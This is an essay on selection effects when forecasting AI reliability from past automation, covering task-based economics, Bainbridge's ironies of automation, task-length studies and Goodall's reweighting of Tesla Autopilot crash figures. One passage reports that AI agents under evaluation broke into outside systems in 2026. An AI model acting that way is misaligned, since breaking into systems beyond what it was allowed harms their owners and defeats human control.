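# Selection Effects in Judging AI Reliability from Earlier Automation Successes

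## The argument from past automation and the objection to it

Most households wash clothes by machine but still fold them by hand. Washing machines run a fixed cycle in a closed drum and have been dependable for generations, whereas folding starts from a heap that is different every time. The service history of washing machines is therefore very little help in predicting how well a robot would fold laundry.

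The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when people predict how well artificial intelligence (AI) will take over human work. The automation record consists of machines' observed successes and failures on the tasks people have given them so far. The forecast concerns the remaining tasks, which people still do when the forecast is made. If people handed over the work that suited machines and kept the rest, the tasks in the record are a poor sample of the remaining ones. A forecast that ignores this suffers from a selection effect, an error caused by observing cases that don't fairly represent the ones being judged.

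### The argument in steps

People who cite the record rarely spell the argument out. In full it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines have taken over a great many tasks and do most of them reliably.
2. The remaining tasks resemble those tasks in whatever makes a machine succeed or fail.
3. So machines will probably do the remaining tasks reliably too.
4. Failures at the remaining tasks will cost about as much as failures have cost so far.
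5. So handing over the remaining tasks will probably be safe.

The selection objection is that premise 2 is false, even though premise 1 is true, since washing machines do work. People chose tasks to automate largely because machines could do them well and cheaply, so the remaining tasks differ from the automated ones in how well machines can do them. Many of the remaining tasks are novel, involve an opponent, or have no clear test of success. Premise 4 is open to a similar doubt, because a cautious organisation first hands over the jobs where a mistake would do little harm.

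If the objection succeeds, it removes a reason for confidence but gives no reason to expect failure. Some tasks stay with people for reasons other than machine weakness, and economist Daniel Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* describes three. People may keep a comparative advantage in the tasks where they lose least against machines, even if machines do everything better. Customers may prefer a human. Some decisions seem to call for human moral judgement. A machine might do much of this work well, so step 3 could be true even if premise 2 is false.

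### Reliability, safety and three kinds of difficult task

Reliability is the share of attempts that a system gets right under stated conditions, so it can change when the conditions change. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an example in which a score drops from 62% to 40% because the mix of tasks changes, even though the system's ability stays the same. Evaluators who know the failure rate in each kind of situation can recompute the total for a new mix, which is called reweighting, but this doesn't help with situations missing from the record.

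Safety is how little harm one should expect, which depends on how often failures happen and how much each one costs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this into a score for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

A violation is a breach of a set rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a violation of severity 1 in one task out of a hundred scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a violation of severity 0.25 in four tasks out of a hundred, although few people would be indifferent between the two. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026)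 describes the harm from agents as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. A long run of benign failures is therefore weak support for premise 4.

The remaining tasks that worry critics fall into three kinds, which can overlap. Examples of all three appear in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

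A novel task is one whose cases differ from those the system was built, trained or tested on. For example, "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to chat with it for more than a few turns.

An adversarial task is one in which someone gains from the system's mistakes and looks for them. Email filtering is an example, because filters face daily phishing messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or similar information. Adversarial tasks are not necessarily beyond machines, since Narayanan and Kapoor count such filters among the defences that have become effective over decades.

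A task is hard to specify when nobody can write down in advance a full test of success. Drafting a legal filing is hard to specify because competent lawyers will disagree about the strategy, whereas sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers. In the interview summarised in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel makes a fair point against exaggerating this difficulty, which is that machine learning already does nuanced things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces. But although nobody can write down the procedure for recognising a face, it is easy to test the result by checking the name against the photograph. For a legal filing, nobody can write down either the procedure or a full test.

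### Who argues from the record

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both cite past warnings about technology. Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* traces the fear of technology back to the myth of Prometheus and observes that fire can burn down cities but also became a foundation of civilisation. In the Munk Debate on AI the same year, LeCun recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press and that people once thought passengers could not breathe on a fast train. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that AI is unusual because it can design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years ago.

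On a charitable reading, both are arguing that alarm is poor evidence of danger, not that AI must be safe because trains were. New technologies have regularly caused alarm, whatever their real dangers.

The flaw in this argument is its list of examples, which suffers from survivorship bias, the mistake of treating cases that passed a hidden filter as if they were the whole group. Writing, printing, trains and computers are on the list because the warnings about them proved wrong or overblown. Passenger airships, carcinogenic food additives and some pesticides are missing because the warnings about them were right. To learn how often alarm is justified, one would need to collect warnings regardless of how they turned out.

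Nobody seems to have such a collection, and the partial ones count against LeCun's argument. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* reports are false negatives, in which a warning existed but nobody took preventive action. The study behind their chapter examined 88 cases proposed as false alarms and accepted only four as regulatory false positives. Neither finding gives a base rate. The agency was looking for lessons, which favours disasters, and the count of four excludes scares that never led to regulation, which would include the fears about fast trains.

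Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument because it already includes selection. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to arrive over decades. They argue that long before a system is given consequential decisions, it "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be taken out of use immediately. Self-driving cars went through this process in public. Each round of driving had to be safe enough to permit the next, and the whole process took over two decades, whereas AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. On this view, the record is good because organisations filter out unreliable machines, and the selection that critics complain about will still protect people when the remaining tasks are automated.

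Their argument also rests on more than the record of past automation. A later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, bases their safety case mainly on the claim that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right aims.

The filter helps only to the extent that good performance at low stakes predicts good performance at high stakes. This is premise 2 applied in smaller steps. Smaller steps help because each one compares similar tasks. But moving from a task with a clear test to one without, or from a cooperative setting to a hostile one, is a large step even if the job title barely changes.

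It also depends on whether organisations apply the filter. In September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation had broken into outside systems, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They said they had also paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, before wide release, and had underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI ability from one task to the next. They maintain that much of their view held up, since the misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. The point about jaggedness does the most damage to the argument from the record, because the more uneven a system's abilities are, the less reliably its success at one task predicts its success at another.

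### Where the objection comes from

No single author seems to have made the full selection objection. It has to be assembled from several arguments, some of them by people who are fairly relaxed about AI. The reply to Andreessen and LeCun contributes the idea that failures get overlooked. Economists explain why some tasks were automated first. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to represent professional work, so test scores accumulate for the tasks that reveal least about that work.

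The logical core is clearest in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026), a paper on what one may conclude from AI test results. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which "grue" describes green things examined before some future date and blue things first examined later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. The observations alone cannot settle which description to extend.

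AI tests raise the same problem without the contrived colours. A model's good score on a set of legal questions is consistent with both "it reasons well about law" and "it answers questions well when the relevant text is supplied". These descriptions imply different performance when a lawyer asks for research on current authority, but more questions of the same type won't show which is correct. The automation record likewise fits both "machines reliably do what people give them" and "machines reliably do what is repetitive, closed and easy to check". If the second description is true, further examples of dependable washing machines don't support the first.

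Reynolds also lists what would help: observing the target cases directly, varying the features that might matter, using background knowledge about which differences are harmless, and repeating the result in really new settings. Vendors of legal-research tools lacked such evidence when they advertised the tools as free of hallucinations (invented content). They based the claim on how the tools worked, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

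### Four ways a record gets selected

The broadest selection effect is in which tasks get automated at all. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the scholar Karen Levy, who notes that truck drivers also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, keep food cold, make repairs, handle paperwork, talk to customers and spend hours moving around a yard until a bay is free. Levy expects machines to take over highway driving long before most of these tasks. Even a perfect record on the highway would therefore cover only one part of the job.

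Selection can also happen among the cases within a task. Suppose an automated phone line answers questions about opening hours and passes every other caller to a member of staff. Its success rate will be very high, but describing it as a success rate for "customer service" hides the fact that staff handled all the other questions.

Human rescue, in which a person corrects a machine's error before it becomes a recorded failure, is harder to spot. For example, a lawyer may correct an AI draft before the client sees it. The client's file then shows how the lawyer and the AI perform together, which is a distortion only if someone uses the file to argue that the lawyer is no longer needed.

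A survey of the self-driving companies that remain leaves out systems that failed and disappeared. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Cruise, a robotaxi company, lost its licence and was heading for closure in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor read these exits as evidence that the market punishes poor safety, and they may well be right. Even so, the average over the survivors is the wrong figure for judging a newcomer.

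### Impressions of what AI finds easy

People seldom consult a full record before they judge a machine. They rely on impressions, which are also subject to selection. The best-known rule of thumb about what machines do well is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it is easy to make computers perform at an adult level on checkers or intelligence tests, but hard to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. AI researchers often repeat this as a law that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

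Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, replies that nobody has ever tested the law, and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Countless tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and researchers do not bother to discuss them. Countless others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and researchers make no headway and look elsewhere. The tasks that get discussed are the ones that are easy for one and hard for the other. Considering only those tasks makes difficulty for people and difficulty for machines look inversely related, even if they are not across all tasks.

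This undermines both optimists who generalise from chess to open-ended work and anyone who is sure that the remaining tasks will stay hard. Computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) ran something close to the missing test in one small domain. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, while the average person solved 67%. Its success was not correlated with human difficulty, so the paradox did not appear in a set of problems that nobody had picked for being interesting to AI researchers.

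Dreyfuss and Raux mainly studied people's expectations. They asked 911 participants to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and asked another 222 the same about a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and about 65% of the hardest, but its true rate was roughly the same at every level of difficulty. In a second step, participants saw the result on one problem and revised their estimate for another. Success on a problem that people find hard raised their estimates more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. This reasoning is sensible when judging a person, but it was a mistake for ChatGPT on these problems because how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would fail on it.

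A further experiment showed how this mistake affects decisions. Participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both sets of problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on the first set and 23% on the second. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the second set. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain black box. The groups were small (59 and 58 people), but the design isolates the step from premise 1 to step 3 fairly well, because some participants saw the AI outperform people on problems people find hard and concluded that it would also outperform them on problems they handle well.

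The same habit can make people too distrustful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed mistakes by a parenting chatbot to 905 current or expecting parents. The chatbot's answers were mostly very useful. All the mistakes were equally useless to the person asking, but some were closer to what a human might have misunderstood. For example, advice on where to install a car seat is a more human mistake than advice on baby food when the question was which car seat to buy. Of the parents who saw the less human kind of mistake, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

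## Which work was automated first, and why the rest stayed with people

Whether the automation record is a fair guide to the remaining tasks depends on how organisations chose what to automate. Economists have studied that choice for decades, usually to explain wages and employment. They break each job into tasks and ask which a machine can do more cheaply than a person.

### Rules, tacit knowledge and tidy surroundings

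*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) became the standard account. It calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine, and so is much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators used to do. The paper's earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched into cards. The computers it discusses were vastly faster than the loom, but someone still had to write down what the machine should do in every contingency.

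For many everyday tasks, nobody can write down the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and economists now call this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. Most adults can drive through a city or read a scrawled cheque, but they can't state the rules they follow. Autor and colleagues therefore classed both as nonroutine, along with managing people, persuading them and solving new problems.

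They put the idea into a simple formula for output:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. The equation adds computer capital to routine labour, so either can replace the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so it becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper. Falling computer prices should therefore move people out of routine tasks and into nonroutine ones.

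US data from 1960 to 1998 fit this prediction. Routine work declined from the 1970s onwards, with the decline concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Those industries had changed little in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. Almost half of the estimated effect on demand for educated workers came from changes in tasks within occupations. For example, a clerk could stop calculating and filing but still be counted as a clerk.

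For several decades, people automated tasks whose rules somebody could write out. Such tasks suit machines, and they are also easy to test, because the rules a machine follows usually define a correct result too. A good record on these tasks is therefore close to guaranteed.

The boundary has moved a long way since then, and machines now read cheques and drive taxis. Autor later described two ways around Polanyi's paradox, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarises in a blog post as environmental control and machine learning. Environmental control means rearranging the surroundings so that the machine needs less flexibility. In machine learning, a system uses examples to infer the rules that nobody can state.

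An essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, discusses one of Autor's examples of environmental control, the Kiva robots that Amazon uses in its warehouses. The robots carried shelves across a floor laid out for them, and human workers picked the items off the shelves. The robots performed well partly because of the floor's layout, and they would not have performed as well on a cluttered street. People kept the job of picking up assorted objects because Amazon couldn't simplify that task by rearranging the warehouse.

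Machine learning weakens the selection objection, since machines are no longer limited to tasks people can write rules for. But it introduces a different filter, because learning from examples works best where there are plenty of examples and a clear way to score the answers, and many of the remaining tasks have neither.

Some tasks are still done by people simply because they are new. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended the task model to include work that technology creates, which people do at first. Computers, for instance, took over much clerical calculation and created programming. New tasks thus keep adding to the work that people do. When a task is new, nobody has yet tried to automate it, so the fact that people do it is little evidence of its difficulty, and forecasters have no record of machines doing it to rely on.

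### What designers leave to operators

The same selection happens inside a single factory, as Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper discusses process plants, where operators supervise automatic equipment from a control room. A designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to remove them from the system, but they are still left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In one plant, normal running and shutdown might be automatic while start-up and emergencies stay manual. Years of smooth automatic running would then be poor evidence of how the controls would handle a start-up.

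Bainbridge's larger worry was that automation makes the leftover tasks harder for people. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while someone out of practice makes it swing above and below the target. Operators who only watch a machine get out of practice, but they have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill. Watching is difficult too, because even a highly motivated person can attend for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Anyone who compares a machine with people on the remaining tasks may therefore be comparing it with people whom earlier automation has made worse at those tasks.

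Automatic equipment can also make its own record look better than it should. A controller may compensate for a developing fault, so the readings look stable and the log contains no failure until the fault is too large to correct.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) found Bainbridge's pattern again in studies of people working with AI that produces text or code. The AI made easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. In one study, programmers using an early version of the coding assistant Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and they were no faster when they did finish. They had trouble judging and debugging code they hadn't written. Current tools make far fewer mistakes, but on Bainbridge's account, human checkers are most likely to miss mistakes that are rare.

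### A cut-off for handing over a task

None of these accounts includes a failure rate, so it is worth working through a small invented example that does. Suppose an organisation automates a task whenever

saving per attempt > failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose an organisation has five tasks it could automate. If automation saves $1 per attempt and a failure does $100 of harm, automating a task is worthwhile only if it fails less than 1% of the time.

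| Task | Failure rate | Expected harm per attempt | Who does it | Failure rate after a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $0.10 | Machine | 0.01% |
| B | 0.3% | $0.30 | Machine | 0.03% |
| C | 0.5% | $0.50 | Machine | 0.05% |
| D | 2% | $2.00 | Person | 0.2% |
| E | 8% | $8.00 | Person | 0.8% |

The automation record covers tasks A, B and C, where the machine's average failure rate is 0.3%. Its average failure rate on D and E would be 5%. A manager who used that record to predict the harm from D and E would expect about 30 cents per attempt, but the average would be $5.

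Suppose better technology cuts every failure rate tenfold. All five tasks then pass the cut-off, so the organisation automates D and E as well. The machine's average failure rate is now 0.03% on the old tasks and 0.5% on the new ones, so the ratio between the two groups is unchanged.

The record's accuracy as a forecast depends on when it is used. The original 0.3% would be roughly right for D and E after the improvement, since their true failure rate is 0.5%. The latest figure for A, B and C would again be off by a factor of seventeen. The original figure does tolerably well because the organisation refuses to automate any task with a failure rate above 1%, so whatever it automates will look fairly reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this filter, and here it protects people even though the machine remains much worse at D and E than at A, B and C.

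The protection requires the organisation to wait and to know the failure rates. Short trials measure those rates poorly. A machine that fails 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 attempts without failing. If an organisation runs short trials on many tasks like D, some will pass by luck and then fail more often in use than they did in the trial.

High harm alone can keep a task with people. Suppose the machine fails at a task F only 0.1% of the time, as it does on A, but each failure costs $20,000. The expected harm is $20 per attempt, while automation saves $1. Even after the tenfold improvement, the expected harm is $2, so people keep doing F. A forecast from the original record would be slightly too pessimistic about the machine's reliability at F but far too optimistic about its safety, because the record shows only 30 cents of harm per attempt. In the argument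 from past automation, premise 2 holds for F but premise 4 fails.

The example leaves out human error. If people got D wrong 3% of the time and a machine got it wrong 2% of the time, the organisation should switch at once. A fuller rule would multiply the harm by the difference between the two failure rates.

### Acemoglu's correction for easy tasks

In Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, there is a rare attempt to put a number on this kind of selection. The question is how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. Acemoglu estimates it by multiplying two things:

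productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

To estimate the share, he starts with tasks that are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could plausibly do them or speed them up. These are worth an estimated 20% of the economy. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, judged 23% of exposed work worth automating, which brings the share down to 4.6%. To estimate the saving, he uses experiments with workers using AI tools, which found an average saving in labour costs of 27%. Labour is only a little over half of total costs, so total costs fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade.

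Acemoglu then argues that even this is probably too high, because the experiments were on easy-to-learn tasks. An easy-to-learn task has an objective measure of success and a fairly simple link between what one does and how it turns out, as in confirming a customer's identity. In a hard-to-learn task, the right action depends on many details of the situation and there is no objective outcome from which to learn. Working out why a patient has had a cough for months is an example. Sorting the exposed tasks along these lines, he classes 72.6% as easy. He keeps the 27% saving in labour costs for those and assumes 7% for the hard ones:

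0.726 × 27% + 0.274 × 7% ≈ 21.5%

Replacing 27% with 21.5% lowers the ten-year productivity gain from 0.66% to 0.53%.

This is reweighting, but the 7% rate is an assumption because the experiments hardly touched hard tasks. The assumption doesn't matter very much. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would be 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, the gain would be the original 0.66%. Correcting for selection can reduce the estimate by at most about a quarter, because nearly three quarters of the exposed tasks are of the kind that researchers tested. That limit doesn't apply to claims about all the remaining tasks, because the calculation leaves out most of the economy.

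Acemoglu also measures cost, not safety. If AI saves 7% on a task but causes a disaster once in ten thousand attempts, the task still counts as a gain unless someone subtracts the cost of the disaster. His correction supports the general claim that early evidence comes from the easier tasks, but he doesn't estimate how much more dangerous the harder ones would be.

Critics have mostly attacked the starting figure. Acemoglu leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do, which were a large part of growth in the age of electricity and cheap steel. He also leaves out useful new tasks and any acceleration of science within the decade. These are serious omissions from a forecast of AI's whole economic effect. Including them would raise the estimate, perhaps by a lot, but wouldn't make the early experiments more representative.

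The complaint that Acemoglu projects results from the chatbots of 2023 across ten years is more relevant here, since better AI could close the gap between easy and hard tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives some sign of this. Experienced workers rated AI answers to thousands of work tasks, and they accepted 56.0% of answers to management tasks without edits, compared with 63.9% for office and administrative support. Management presumably contains more hard-to-learn tasks, yet the gap is far smaller than the four-to-one ratio Acemoglu assumes. The comparison is loose, because an acceptable answer isn't the same as a cost saving.

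*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, estimates that individual firms would find about 11% of exposed labour costs worth automating. Using that figure in place of 23% would roughly halve Acemoglu's estimate. But both percentages are for computer vision, AI that interprets images, and Acemoglu was already extrapolating when he applied the 23% to AI in general. Li and colleagues also expect the share to rise sharply if one system can serve every firm that has the same task.

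### Cost, law and customers

Many tasks stay with people for reasons such as cost, not because machines do them badly, and this weakens the selection objection. Svanberg and colleagues imagine a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. This checking costs the bakery about $14,000 a year. A camera and a trained system could do it, but they would cost far more to build and maintain.

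A company with hundreds of bakers might well find the same system worth buying. The large company would then have automated a task that people still do at the small one, and its experience would be quite a good guide for the small company. Premise 2 has little wrong with it when cost is the only reason people still do a task.

To see how common this is, Svanberg and colleagues identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses outside farming. They surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a worker must be to keep the job. They then compared wages with the estimated five-year cost of a system that accurate, including data, computing and regular retraining. The tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, describes two phases of automation, in which tasks already worth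 automating go first and the rest follow once AI becomes cheaper or is sold in new ways.

Cost and difficulty are partly linked, however. In these models, the cost of a system rises steeply with the accuracy it needs, and Li and colleagues find that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. It is often cheapest to let the AI do the part it handles well and pay people to do the rest. Most of the savings in their 11% come from this partial automation, so selection occurs again among the cases within a task.

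Law and public opinion keep other tasks with people. Bainbridge expected people to stay in some control rooms because the public would not accept a high-risk system without them. Such constraints tend to apply where a failure would do great harm, so the tasks they protect resemble task F. Even if the machine were perfectly reliable at these tasks, the low harm in the record would still be misleading. Other reasons need not be related to difficulty or harm, such as slow adoption or a customer's preference for dealing with a person, which Susskind cites. Mertens and colleagues point out that their tests gave the AI all the information it needed, which can be difficult or expensive to arrange in a real firm.

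Suppose, in the five-task example, that the law reserves task A for people and the organisation is too small for automating B to be worthwhile. The record then consists of C alone, with a failure rate of 0.5%, while the machine would average 2.6% on the remaining tasks, A, B, D and E. The gap shrinks from about seventeenfold to about fivefold. But the average is a poor guide to any one of the four tasks, because the machine would do A and B very well and E badly. To predict how it would do on each, a forecaster has to find out why people still do that task.

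### How AI success falls with task length

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know how quickly AI gets worse as tasks get longer. They contrast two possibilities, which they call crashing waves and rising tides. Under crashing waves, AI nearly always succeeds on tasks up to a certain length and nearly always fails on longer ones, and progress increases that length. Under rising tides, the success rate declines gently as tasks get longer, and progress raises it at all lengths at once. If the crashing waves account were right, a good record on one-hour tasks could be almost no evidence of how AI would do on four-hour tasks.

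The study began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do. GPT-4 screened the catalogue for tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. The data cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples of them, each attempted by five models from a pool of 41. People with experience of the job estimated how long each example would take a person and gave the models' answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale of 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

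Across all models, 60% of answers reached 7. About half (49.7%) were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. To measure the effect of length, they fitted the equation

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(time the task takes a person)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They estimated β at −0.27. An AI that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length would then succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long.

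METR, a research organisation that tests AI mainly on software and research tasks, had earlier found a much steeper decline. Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, which would take the same AI from 60% to about 34% on tasks ten times as long. For tasks a hundred times as long, the shallower slope implies 47% and the steeper one 15%.

They ruled out some explanations for the difference. Dropping METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference, typically by a factor of 5.5. They think it more likely comes from the type of task, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs are open-ended. That seems plausible, but some of the flatness could then come from lenient marking. One bug can make a program fail, whereas a rater may accept a long report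 that contains a mistake, particularly as nobody had to act on the report.

Taken at face value, a flat slope weakens one version of the selection objection. If the remaining tasks differ from the automated ones only in being longer, the record on short tasks is a reasonable guide to them, at least for written work. But a flat slope also means that short tasks are not especially safe. Through the third quarter of 2025, the best models reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. If full automation required a failure rate of 1% or lower, practically none of these tasks would qualify. In the first version of the study, published in March 2026, Mertens and colleagues concluded that a flat slope delays near-perfect performance and gives workers more time to adjust where employers tolerate few errors.

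Success rates have been rising quickly. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, and near-perfect success at producing work of average human quality by about 2035. They regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The newest models they tested are from 2025, so at least the measured success rates are already out of date. Even a 97% success rate would mean three failures in every hundred attempts, three times the cut-off in the example.

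The tasks in the study had also been filtered. GPT-4 had removed those where a language model would be of little use, and each remaining task had to fit into a single prompt, with no need to open files, use software or ask a colleague. This filtering affected the results by occupation. Success was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%, and lowest in legal work, at 49.8%. The repair tasks in the sample were the ones with a substantial written part, because the screening had removed the purely physical work, so the figures don't show that a chatbot is better at repair work than at legal work.

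## Driver assistance: a crash record corrected for the roads it was earned on

Even when a machine can do a task, people may use it only for some cases, as drivers do when they switch driver assistance on and off. Between 2018 and 2021, drivers used Tesla's Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Autopilot's crash record therefore looked better than it would have on an ordinary mix of roads.

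Engineers use the term "operational profile" for the situations a system encounters in use and how often each occurs. When that profile changes, reweighting corrects the system's record for the change.

### Tesla's reports from 2018 to 2021

Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over with little or no notice. This makes it a Level 2 system on the scale published by the engineering body SAE International. Level 1 features control either steering or speed, and Level 3 is the lowest level at which the driver can stop supervising, at least in some conditions.

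Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports in 2018. They gave the average miles between crashes for cars with Autopilot engaged, for cars without Autopilot but with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and for cars with neither. Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or similar restraint went off. From July 2018 to March 2021, cars on Autopilot went 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes as cars with active safety features alone. On average, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower.

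Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, worked out how much of that difference came from the roads. The preprint's abstract wrongly puts Autopilot at Level 3 and the comparison cars at Level 2. The body correctly gives Level 2 for Autopilot and Level 1 for the active safety features.

### Goodall's correction

The correction starts from a formula for the overall crash rate:

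overall rate = sum over all situations of (share of miles in the situation × crash rate in the situation)

Goodall separated freeways from other roads. The share of miles driven on each came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over about 323,000 miles. Roads with a speed limit of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of the Autopilot miles and 30% of the comparison miles. The crash rates came from a larger US study that recorded 3,500 drivers between 2012 and 2014. Those drivers had 386 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as many.

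If the freeway crash rate is set to 1, the two mixes of roads give:

Autopilot's roads: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 ≈ 1.07

comparison roads: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 ≈ 1.71

The first figure is about 37% lower than the second, so Autopilot would have had a 37% lower crash rate even if it made no difference to safety on either kind of road. Tesla reported a rate 0.57 times that of the comparison cars, and the difference in roads alone would produce a ratio of 0.63. Dividing 0.57 by 0.63 gives about 0.90, so the 43% advantage shrinks to about 10%.

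Even the 10% varied from quarter to quarter. After the correction, Autopilot's crash rate was about a third lower than the comparison rate in the first quarter of 2020 but higher in two of the eleven quarters.

Goodall had no separate crash figures for Autopilot on each type of road, so he assumed that it would crash 2.01 times as often off the freeway, a ratio taken from people driving their own cars. If Autopilot's true ratio was above about 2.3, its advantage on the comparison cars' mix of roads disappears, and at 3 its crash rate there would be 19% higher than theirs. The freeway result depends less on this assumption. With a ratio of 3, Autopilot would be 15% better on freeways instead of 10%. The correction is therefore fair evidence about freeways, where Autopilot did most of its driving, but weak evidence about other roads.

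The miles differed in more than road type. Drivers often switched Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave the freeway, which are riskier than cruising in a lane. Tesla's owners were concentrated between 50 and 70 years old, and Goodall estimated that adjusting for age would raise the reported crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment applies both with and without Autopilot, so it matters mainly for comparisons with the general public.

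In January 2023, Tesla revised its past figures and merged the two groups without Autopilot into one. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the old and new figures for the same eleven quarters. Autopilot's average rate barely changed, but the comparison rate rose from 48.7 to 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, so Autopilot's advantage grew from 43% to about 62%.

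The new comparison rate is hard to explain. Merging two groups should produce a rate between theirs, but in most quarters the merged rate was higher than both. Tesla said it had found duplicated crashes and mileage, among other errors. Goodall considered several explanations but could not confirm any.

### Tesla's figures in 2026

Tesla's main claims are now about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets but is still a Level 2 system. According to the news site Electrek, Tesla reported on its safety page in 2026 one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint.

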